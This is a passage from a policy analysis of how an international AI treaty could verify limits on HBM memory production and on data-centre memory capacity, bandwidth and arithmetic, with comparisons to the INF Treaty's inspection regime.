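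The maker tests every finished stack before selling it. An inspector could count what the treaty limits at this point without adjusting for yield, because the failed stacks have already been removed. But the inspector would have to record the gigabytes in each stack as well as the number of stacks. *SK하이닉스 "HBM 적층 단수 하향, 주문이 공급 2배 상회 영향"* (이, 2026) reported that SK Hynix said on its October earnings call that some customers were choosing stacks with fewer layers to get more stacks out of a limited supply. From 1.2 million good dies of 3 GB each, a maker can build 100,000 stacks of twelve or 150,000 stacks of eight. Both hold 3.6 PB, but the shorter stacks have 50% more total bandwidth if each stack runs at the same speed.

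Finally, the maker ships the stacks to a company that mounts them beside processors. The sender's and receiver's records should agree, since one company is paying the other for them. Inspectors could not count finished chips instead, because the number of stacks per chip varies too much. The H100 has five, and AnandTech reports that TSMC planned interposers with room for up to 12 HBM4 stacks.

The best quantity for a treaty to limit at the factory is the total gigabytes in stacks that pass the final test. Inspectors could check that total against counts from earlier production stages. If a maker's wafers should have produced 35 million stacks and it reported 25 million, inspectors could ask to see the scrap.

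### The machines and their makers

Inspectors could also count machines, because a factory can't process more wafers than its equipment allows. The table lists the equipment makers that Patel and colleagues name and uses Epoch AI's list to show which machines are under export controls on sales to China. Epoch AI made its list with Huawei's plan to stack processor dies in mind, but HBM lines use most of the same machines. The testing row adds the two best-known makers of chip testers.

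| Job | Main makers | Export-controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's machines are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Gluing wafers to carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic | No |
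| Bonding dies with heat and pressure | Hanmi, Hanwha, ASMPT, Besi | Not in Epoch AI's list |
| Bonding dies without solder | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Inspecting wafers and bonds | KLA, Onto, Camtek | No |
| Electrical testing | Advantest, Teradyne | Not in Epoch AI's list |

A dispute in 2025 showed how much equipment makers know about memory factories. Hanmi, a Korean company with a near monopoly on HBM bonders at the time, withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix after SK Hynix bought machines from a rival. Patel and colleagues judged that without the engineers, SK Hynix would have become unable to ship its main products within weeks or months. When engineers have to visit that often, their company knows where its bonders are and roughly how heavily they are used. An inspectorate could ask a few such companies for delivery and service records and compare them with the memory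 makers' declarations.

Equipment orders would also give early warning. 권 learned of SK Hynix's plans for Cheongju from equipment suppliers, who expected to deliver the machines in the first half of 2027.

Machine counts are less useful for estimating output. SK Hynix heats stacks in batches to join all their layers at once, while Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer separately. Two factories with the same number of bonding machines could therefore produce quite different numbers of stacks.

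Export controls make this kind of monitoring harder in China. The Wire China reports that the Biden administration made a private deal with Japan and the Netherlands to tighten equipment sales to CXMT. A Chinese factory that can't buy foreign machines will buy Chinese ones, and foreign inspectors would have no independent records of those sales. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company Naura unveiled its own solderless bonder in March 2026. To use equipment records as evidence, negotiators would have to get them from Chinese suppliers too.

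### From wafers to gigabytes

Suppose inspectors could count only wafers. They would have to estimate the rest:

gigabytes per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield × gigabytes per die

Here yield means the share of all dies on the wafers that end up in working stacks.

Micron's expected 100,000 wafers a month are a convenient example. A stack of twelve HBM3E dies holds 36 GB, according to Tom's Hardware, so each die holds 3 GB. If a die covers about 125 mm², the top of the range The Next Platform assumed for a stack, roughly 500 whole dies fit on a 300 mm wafer.

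In a year, Micron would process 1.2 million wafers containing 600 million dies. If every die ended up in a working stack, the stacks would hold 1,800 PB. The table shows the output at more realistic yields.

| Yield | Stacks per year | Memory per year | Equal to the memory of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 million | 900 PB | 11 million H100s |
| 60% | 30 million | 1,080 PB | 14 million H100s |
| 70% | 35 million | 1,260 PB | 16 million H100s |
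| 80% | 40 million | 1,440 PB | 18 million H100s |

Reuters reported a yield of around 70% for SK Hynix's HBM3E. Micron's could easily be ten points higher or lower, and the newer HBM4 adds uncertainty. The top and bottom rows differ by 540 PB, about three times the memory in all the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. So even with a perfect count of Micron's wafers, an inspector would not know its output well enough to enforce a cap.

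Other estimates point to the same problem. Epoch AI's figures for NVIDIA in 2028 imply about 680 GB per wafer, compared with 1,050 GB in the 70% row. Some of the difference comes from the five-month lag in Epoch AI's model, and the rest presumably from lower yields or different dies.

Small changes in manufacturing have a large effect on HBM output. If the success rate of each bond in a twelve-die stack fell from 99% to 98%, the share of stacks that survive would fall from 89% to 78%, and every failed stack wastes good dies.

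Inspectors can settle the number of dies per wafer by measuring one die from a sample of the product. If the die is 100 mm², a wafer would hold about 640 dies instead of 500, which would raise every row of the table by 28%. One measurement can't settle yield, because it varies from month to month and only company employees measure it.

Inspectors could also check a company's claim to have switched wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM, because a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds about three times as many bits. Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages* reports that Micron gave this ratio for DDR5 and HBM3E in 2024, and it fits TrendForce's estimate that HBM will supply 9% of DRAM bits at the end of 2026. If a company claimed to have moved 10,000 wafers from HBM to DDR5, the total number of bits it sells should rise by about twice the number those wafers supplied as HBM. If its sales didn't rise, inspectors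 would have a reason to look for undeclared HBM stacks.

### Monitoring at the factory gate

Inspectors have watched factories continuously before. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, at a plant in Votkinsk. It continued to assemble the SS-25 there, a permitted longer-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside.

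The treaty therefore let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant's gate for as long as 13 years. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and later X-rayed the missile canisters. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for an American missile. The monitoring ended in 2001.

HBM presents a similar difficulty because it leaves the same factory as ordinary DRAM, which is permitted. But a missile needs a very large vehicle, whereas a thousand HBM stacks would fit in a coffee cup. Together they would hold 36 TB, as much memory as 450 H100s have. Watching the factory gate would therefore be nearly useless, and inspectors would have to watch the final test line instead.

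They would also need to count accurately, because every stack is legal until the total exceeds the cap. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, one banned missile at the gate would have proved a violation. In the 70% row, Micron alone would finish about 96,000 stacks a day. If inspectors missed 1% of them, they would miss about 350,000 stacks a year, enough memory for about 157,000 H100s.

People couldn't keep up with counting HBM stacks as they are made, but each stack has to pass through a test machine anyway. The parties could attach a sealed recorder to every tester to log each stack's serial number, capacity and test result. Inspectors would then check the seals, compare the log with shipments, and make sure no stacks bypassed the testers. A maker could try to ship untested stacks, but the buyer would lose an expensive processor each time a bad one ended up in a finished package.

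### Who would have to report

The three companies would object to some of this. Patel and colleagues describe the layout of the vertical connections as proprietary and one of the main ways the makers' products differ. The makers also guard their yield figures. SK Hynix told investors in October that its HBM4 yield had beaten the plan, but it gave no figure.

Total output is less secret. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), which is updated every quarter, covers each supplier's HBM output and its capacity for making vertical connections. By counting finished stacks, an inspectorate would learn only a more accurate version of a number that TrendForce's clients can already buy. It could publish a combined total and keep each company's figures confidential. For visits inside the plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure called managed access, which lets a plant cover sensitive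 equipment while inspectors check what they came to see.

South Korea's consent would be harder to replace than the companies'. The United States and China would probably be the main parties, but inspectors would have to do most of their counting in South Korea. The INF Treaty raised the same problem because the United States had based missiles in Western Europe. Five European governments signed a separate agreement with Washington that let Soviet inspectors visit bases in their countries. South Korea could sign a similar agreement covering its factories without becoming a full party to the cap.

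It would want something in return. SK Hynix earned an operating profit of about $62 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). The company has signed long-term contracts with 14 large customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and a cap in those years could force it to break some of these contracts. How much it would lose is unclear, because a limit on supply would also push prices up, and customers were already asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK Hynix could deliver.

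Taiwan, where Micron makes HBM and TSMC packages it, raises a different difficulty because Beijing does not recognise its government. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades although Taiwan is not a member, so negotiators would have a model for inspecting these factories.

### The lines that inspectors can see least

American AI chips depend almost entirely on the three large makers, so counting at their factories would give China a good view of American supply. It would not give the United States a similar view of Chinese supply. Tom's Hardware notes that accounts of Chinese factories' capacity and HBM progress rest largely on anonymous reporting. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that XMC makes the wafers for Huawei's own HBM and that another Chinese company, SJSemi, packages them, but Huawei doesn't say who makes its memory.

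China would therefore have to declare every HBM line itself and admit inspectors to each one. Inspectors would also need to visit the ordinary DRAM factories. CXMT could process more than 600,000 wafers a month with the factories it is planning. If it secretly moved a tenth of them to HBM3E, it would produce about 270 PB a year even at its low yields, as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from all Chinese makers in 2028.

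A hidden conversion on that scale would need dozens of machines to etch, fill and thin the wafers. Inspectors could search a DRAM factory for this equipment without learning anything about the circuits made there, and could return at short notice. The same rule would have to apply to Samsung and SK Hynix, which, according to Tom's Hardware, run some of their biggest plants in China.

### When memory joins the processor

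Counting finished stacks depends on memory leaving its factory as a separate part, and chip designers plan to change that. According to Epoch AI, the reason is that doubling the width of a processor die can quadruple its area and arithmetic throughput but only doubles the edge where HBM connects. Memory bonded to the face of the processor could gain bandwidth in proportion to the area. NVIDIA has longer-term plans to stack memory directly on the processor, and Huawei argues that stacking could raise its own chips' memory bandwidth.

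As an intermediate step, NVIDIA's custom base dies move some of the circuitry that controls memory from the processor into the base of the HBM stack. The stack leaves the memory factory as a unit, so inspectors could still count it. But if makers keep adding logic to the base, the stack might eventually qualify as a processor under a treaty that defined HBM as memory alone.

Bonding memory directly onto the processor would remove the final test of separate stacks. The memory maker might instead send thinned dies to the company that assembles the chip. Inspectors would then count good dies as they left the memory maker and gigabytes in the finished chips. Some dies would fail during assembly, so inspectors would have to account for the yield, which they can ignore when they count finished stacks. An assembler could also bond a whole wafer of memory to a whole wafer of processors before cutting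 either. There would then be no separate memory dies or stacks, and the only exact count would be the number of finished chips times the capacity of each.

This would help a treaty because nobody could easily move memory from an old chip to a new one, so parties would have fewer loose stacks to hide.

The change will probably take years. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that memory makers had postponed solderless bonding within HBM stacks from HBM4 to a later version, because it is difficult and expensive with many layers. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to stack processor dies in 2028 and Huawei to do so in its AI chips in 2030, with stacking memory on the processor a longer-term aim for both. A treaty that took effect before then could begin by counting stacks, as long as its text limited the gigabytes of DRAM on AI chips, however the maker attached that memory.

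## Whether memory is easier to count than arithmetic

Counts at the HBM factories cover only new memory. To check the chips a party already runs, inspectors would have to visit its data centres, where they could count memory capacity, memory bandwidth or arithmetic throughput. Capacity is the easiest of the three to establish and the hardest for an owner to change. Bandwidth is not clearly easier to count than arithmetic, because both depend on speeds that the chip's maker sets.

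Inspectors would first have to find the chips, whichever unit the parties chose. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the world's AI chips to specific buildings.

### One server, counted three ways

Suppose the inspectors examine a DGX B200, an NVIDIA server with eight B200 chips. NVIDIA lists it with 1,440 GB of memory and 64 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

Counting the chips in a server and multiplying by the memory in each gives its memory capacity. A B200 has eight stacks of 24 GB, or 192 GB, so a server with eight B200s has 1,536 GB installed. NVIDIA lists 1,440 GB, or 180 GB per chip, presumably because it keeps some memory in reserve. A treaty would have to specify whether it counts installed or usable memory, which differ here by about 7%.

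Part numbers would usually be enough to identify the chips. If the inspectors suspected false labels, they could remove a sample and X-ray it. The memory stacks sit beside the processor as separate blocks, so the image should show how many there are. It wouldn't show how many gigabytes each die holds, which the inspectors would have to get from the memory maker. They might also have to tell real stacks from blank silicon, because a manufacturer may fill an unused place on the package to support the structure. The H100, for example, uses only five of its six places for stacks.

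A program that fills the memory would confirm the usable amount. Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*, report that 189,471 mebibytes were visible to software on one chip of a related system, the GB200. That is 185 GB if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes and 199 GB if it means a billion. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* gives 13.4 TB for 72 chips, or 186 GB each, so the company evidently uses the 2³⁰-byte gigabyte. Drafters would need to define the gigabyte, because two honest parties could otherwise disagree by 7%.

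For bandwidth, the inspectors need two more numbers:

bandwidth = stacks × data wires per stack × bits per second on each wire ÷ 8

The number of wires per stack depends on the generation of HBM, and each of the B200's stacks has 1,024. At 8 billion bits a second on each wire, eight stacks provide 8,192 GB/s, which fits NVIDIA's figure. But an X-ray can't show the speed of a wire, so inspectors have to rely on the chip's settings or run a speed test.

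Memory speed tests tend to give results well below the rated bandwidth. Graddon and colleagues measured 3,963 GB/s in one test of a GB200 chip's HBM and 4,606 GB/s in another, about 50% and 58% of the 8 TB/s that NVIDIA's figures imply. They were comparing ways of placing data, so these may not be the highest speeds possible. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) calls fair measurement of HBM bandwidth challenging and describes the tuning that the test software needed for AMD's MI300X.

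Power limits also affect measured memory bandwidth. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) ran H100s and H200s at power limits from 200 to 700 watts in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*. The H200 drew at least 550 watts to sustain its full bandwidth and slowed down at limits of 300 watts or less, but its memory clock stayed at 3,201 MHz throughout. Inspectors might therefore learn more from the clock setting than from a timed test, if they could trust the chip's software to report the setting correctly.

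Arithmetic throughput depends on the number format and on whether the figure assumes the chip skips zeros. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives the advertised speeds for a board of eight B200s. Each total processing performance (TPP) figure in the table is half the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. Halving removes the effect of skipping zeros, and NVIDIA does the same in its own lists.

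| Number format | Advertised speed | Without skipping zeros | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 144,000 TFLOP/s | 72,000 TFLOP/s | 288,000 |
| 8-bit | 72,000 TFLOP/s | 36,000 TFLOP/s | 288,000 |
| 16-bit | 36,000 TFLOP/s | 18,000 TFLOP/s | 288,000 |

The highest and lowest speeds differ eightfold, but TPP is the same in every row. An inspector who knows the chip model can therefore look up its arithmetic performance as easily as its memory.

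TPP doesn't always remove the ambiguity, as MIRI's limit showed for the B300. The speeds in NVIDIA's *DGX B300* give a server of eight B300s a TPP of 432,000 at 4 bits and 288,000 at 8. NVIDIA's pages for its next board, which has eight Rubin chips, give different 8-bit speeds. One page gives 140,000 TFLOP/s for training, and another gives a preliminary 272,000, which may include the gain from skipping zeros.

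Published capacity figures vary less. NVIDIA lists 2.1 TB of memory for the DGX B300, while the web page *NVIDIA DGX B300* cites a user guide that lists 2.3 TB, about 10% more.

A single test can prove that a chip exceeds its declared arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth, but a chip that only matches the declared figure in a test might still go faster with different software or more power. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires laboratories to confirm that chips for export to China perform "at or below" the specifications in the licence application, which is the harder claim to prove.

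### Changes by the maker or the owner

Chip makers run the same generation of HBM at different speeds. The first two rows of the table show an example from *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture*. The other rows use specifications from several sources.

| Chip | Memory | Stacks | Total bandwidth | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (PCIe version) | HBM2E | 5 | 1.56 TB/s | 311 GB/s |
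| NVIDIA H800 (PCIe version) | HBM2E | 5 | 2.04 TB/s | 408 GB/s |
| NVIDIA H200 | HBM3E | 6 | 4.8 TB/s | 800 GB/s |
| NVIDIA B200 | HBM3E | 8 | 8 TB/s | 1,000 GB/s |
| NVIDIA Rubin, early shipments | HBM4 | 8 | About 20 TB/s | 2,500 GB/s |
| NVIDIA Rubin, target | HBM4 | 8 | 22 TB/s | 2,750 GB/s |

The A100 and H800 figures come from *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025), which attributes the difference in bandwidth to the memory clock. Both chips have 5,120 data wires, but the memory runs at 1,215 MHz on the A100 and 1,593 MHz on the H800. An inspector who counted five HBM2E stacks on each chip would not know from the count that the H800 had 31% more bandwidth.

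Rubin's bandwidth changed several times before the chip shipped. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* lists 13 TB/s in March 2025, 20.5 in September and 22 at the start of 2026, with about 20 expected in early shipments. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA's demand for faster memory made all three HBM makers rework their designs. The eight stacks that Wccftech describes would hold 288 GB at any of these speeds.

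A chip's name is also a poor guide to its memory capacity and bandwidth. The H100s that Ujeniya and colleagues tested had 94 GB of memory and 2.41 TB/s of bandwidth, while the H100 NVL has 94 GB and 3.9 TB/s, and the standard H100 has 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s. Inspectors would have to record the exact version, because bandwidth can differ by more than 60% between H100s.

An owner could change a chip's speed after installation without touching the hardware. NVIDIA makes the B200's power limit configurable up to 1,000 watts, so an owner could lower it before an inspection and raise it afterwards. A manufacturer could also hold a chip below its full speed and release the rest in a software update. In March 2021, NVIDIA accidentally published a driver that removed its limit on cryptocurrency mining with one of its gaming cards.

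Adding memory capacity takes a workshop, new memory stacks and usually new chips, although H20s with 141 GB instead of 96 GB exist. The laboratory tests in the January 2026 export rule happen before export, so they would miss later changes. A treaty that counted bandwidth or arithmetic would need repeat tests for as long as a chip was in use. An inspector who had confirmed a chip's memory capacity and sealed the chip would have less to recheck.

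Drafters could avoid some disputes over speed by counting each stack at the highest speed its memory maker had certified, but this would overcount the bandwidth of chips that run their memory more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* implies that Micron's HBM3E reaches about 1,200 GB/s per stack, so an H200 that used it would count for 50% more bandwidth than it delivers.

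### A count of chips and a count of training

A treaty might limit the operations used to train a model instead of the hardware a party owns. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions regulatory figures for both, 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster and 10²⁵ total operations for a training run. A cluster at the first limit would reach the second in about 28 hours at full speed, so inspectors have to know how the cluster was used to enforce the second limit.

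The specifications give only an upper limit on the work a server could have done. Running at full speed for a year without skipping zeros, a DGX B200 would perform about 5.7 × 10²³ operations at 16 bits, 1.1 × 10²⁴ at 8 bits and 2.3 × 10²⁴ at 4 bits. MIRI's draft treaty would allow up to 10²⁴ operations for a new model, so whether one server could break the limit in a year depends on the number format. Real training would reach only part of these speeds.

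Inspectors couldn't calculate the work precisely even if they knew the program. *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (2026) used detailed measurements of the B200 to predict how long seven test programs would take, with errors ranging from 0.4% to 45%.

Inspectors would need a record of how chips are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that data centres keep a register of what their chips do. A verifier would rerun some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and the operator would then show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a secret training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones. Ruling out undeclared uses includes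 accounting for how every known data centre's time is used and searching for hidden data centres.

A memory count helps with only a small part of this. It can rule out models that are too large for the hardware, but the B200 server's 1,440 GB would hold DeepSeek V4 Pro whether or not anyone had run it there. DRAM also loses its contents when the power goes off. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure processors that could save snapshots of a chip's memory during operation. These would be evidence of use, but they would contain the secrets that operators most want to protect.

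Power and bandwidth readings are less intrusive but easier to fake. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40% of the hardware's capacity and answering users uses 20%. A violator could halve the training speed so that its readings match those from answering users, though the run would take twice as long. They also point out that a small model with a long context can need as much memory as a large model with a short one, so heavy memory use doesn't identify the model.

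### The cases compared

The table puts the earlier cases side by side.

| Case | What was counted | What the count missed | Who was most constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gigabytes held and read for each token | Most of the cost of pre-training | Operators that write long answers |
| US export rules | Bandwidth of stacks and chips, alongside TPP | Capacity, and memory made or already held in China | Chinese buyers |
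| MIRI's draft treaty | Capacity and arithmetic throughput of each cluster | Bandwidth, and models split across sites | Owners of chips with much memory and little arithmetic |
| Huawei's Ascend 950PR | HBM | 96 PB a year, if the chip's memory is not HBM | Designers without a substitute for HBM |
| Cerebras and Groq | HBM or all DRAM | The SRAM that holds the model | Chip makers that use HBM |
| DeepSeek's memory savings | A fixed number of gigabytes | Two to eight times as much work per gigabyte each year | Developers that adopt the methods late |
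| China's 2024 stockpile | Stacks received | Scrap, and stacks from indirect routes | China, which would have to document old losses |
| CXMT's production | Petabytes of HBM a year | Arithmetic per gigabyte | NVIDIA at first, and Huawei as well by 2028 |
| The three HBM makers | Gigabytes in finished stacks | Undeclared Chinese lines and older stock | SK Hynix and Samsung |

In several of the hardware cases, the restricted party could switch to something the limit did not cover, such as slower DRAM, SRAM or a chip with more arithmetic per gigabyte. The DeepSeek designs did the same through software. Counting more precisely would not have helped in these cases, because the definition left out the relevant quantity.

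The stockpile and the HBM makers raise a different problem, because inspectors would know exactly what to count but would lack trustworthy records for some of it. A narrow definition, such as HBM alone, reduces this problem but worsens the first.

The cases differ most in who loses. MIRI's capacity limit falls hardest on owners of H20s and Huawei's 950DTs, while an equal yearly limit on HBM would cut NVIDIA's output first.

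### Capping capacity, bandwidth or both

Memory capacity is the strongest candidate for a limit if the parties care most about verification. Inspectors can add up gigabytes at the factory, confirm them in an installed chip and expect the number to stay the same. A capacity limit also affects which models a small site can hold, which is the limit's purpose in MIRI's amendment.

However, memory with the same capacity can perform very differently. Micron's HBM4 stack holds 36 GB, the same as its HBM3E stack, but has 2.3 times the bandwidth. The capacity counted also depends on which types of memory the treaty includes. NVIDIA lists 20.7 TB of HBM4 and 54 TB of LPDDR5X in its Vera Rubin rack, so counting both would give a total 3.6 times as large as counting HBM4 alone.

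An operator could also let a model overflow its HBM into the server's ordinary memory. On the GB200, Graddon and colleagues found that bandwidth fell from above 4.6 TB/s to 968 or 1,214 GB/s when the data was 125% of the HBM's capacity. So a capacity cap would slow an oversized model considerably but not stop it from running.

Bandwidth seems the best quantity to count if the parties want to limit how fast they can serve models and run reinforcement learning. The server's ordinary memory would add little to the total. In Graddon and colleagues' tests, a GB200 chip read it at 304 GB/s, about 8% of the speed it reached with HBM. But inspectors would have more work, because they would have to verify a speed that the maker or owner can change. SRAM chips would also need separate treatment.

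Capping both capacity and bandwidth would close some of these gaps. Suppose a treaty limited a party to the memory of 10,000 standard H100s, which is 800 TB of capacity and 33,500 TB/s of bandwidth. The next table shows how many chips of each type would fit within both limits and how much arithmetic those chips could do.

| Chip | Allowed by capacity | Allowed by bandwidth | Allowed by both | Arithmetic under both |
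|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| NVIDIA B200 | 4,400 | 4,200 | 4,200 | 9,500 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2,800 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 13,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 6,300 | 20,900 | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 5,600 | 8,400 | 5,600 | 2,800 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 8,300 | 8,400 | 8,300 | 1,300 |

The bandwidth limit restricts NVIDIA's newest chip, and the capacity limit restricts both of Huawei's. Under both limits, a Rubin fleet would have nearly five times the arithmetic of a 950DT fleet, compared with about three times under the bandwidth limit alone. China would therefore have reason to oppose adding a capacity limit. Even with both limits, the permitted arithmetic ranges from 1,300 to 13,500 H100-equivalents, so a treaty meant to restrain pre-training would still need an arithmetic limit.

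US law already uses both memory bandwidth and arithmetic to decide which chips a rule covers. The January export rule does this, and so does a 25% tariff on chips that fall within certain ranges of both TPP and DRAM bandwidth, which EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* explains.

The parties could instead combine the quantities into one score. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which proposes a unit for metering computing capacity, gives initial weights of 0.35 to arithmetic, 0.20 to memory capacity, 0.25 to memory bandwidth, and the rest to chip-to-chip links and energy efficiency. If the first three weights were rescaled to add up to one, a weighted average would count an H20 as 0.74 of an H100, a 950DT as 1.04, and one Cerebras WSE-3 wafer as nearly 2,000 because of its SRAM bandwidth. One score would be simple to cap, but a party could give up a quantity that mattered little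 to it to get more of one that mattered a lot, and negotiators would fight over every weight.

The most modest option is to cap arithmetic and use memory only to check the declarations. A party that declared 100,000 H100s would need 500,000 memory stacks. If suppliers' records showed 600,000 and packaging had destroyed 5% of the stacks that went through it, about 74,000 would be unexplained, enough for nearly 15,000 more H100s. The memory records would come from different companies than the chip records, so a party hiding chips would have to falsify both.

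This check needs the number of HBM stacks in each type of chip, because the ratio of memory to arithmetic changes over time. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, NVIDIA's 16-bit arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while HBM bandwidth grew about fourfold. The check also can't detect chips without HBM. But if it were wrong, inspectors would ask questions, whereas the same mistake in a memory cap could put a party in violation.
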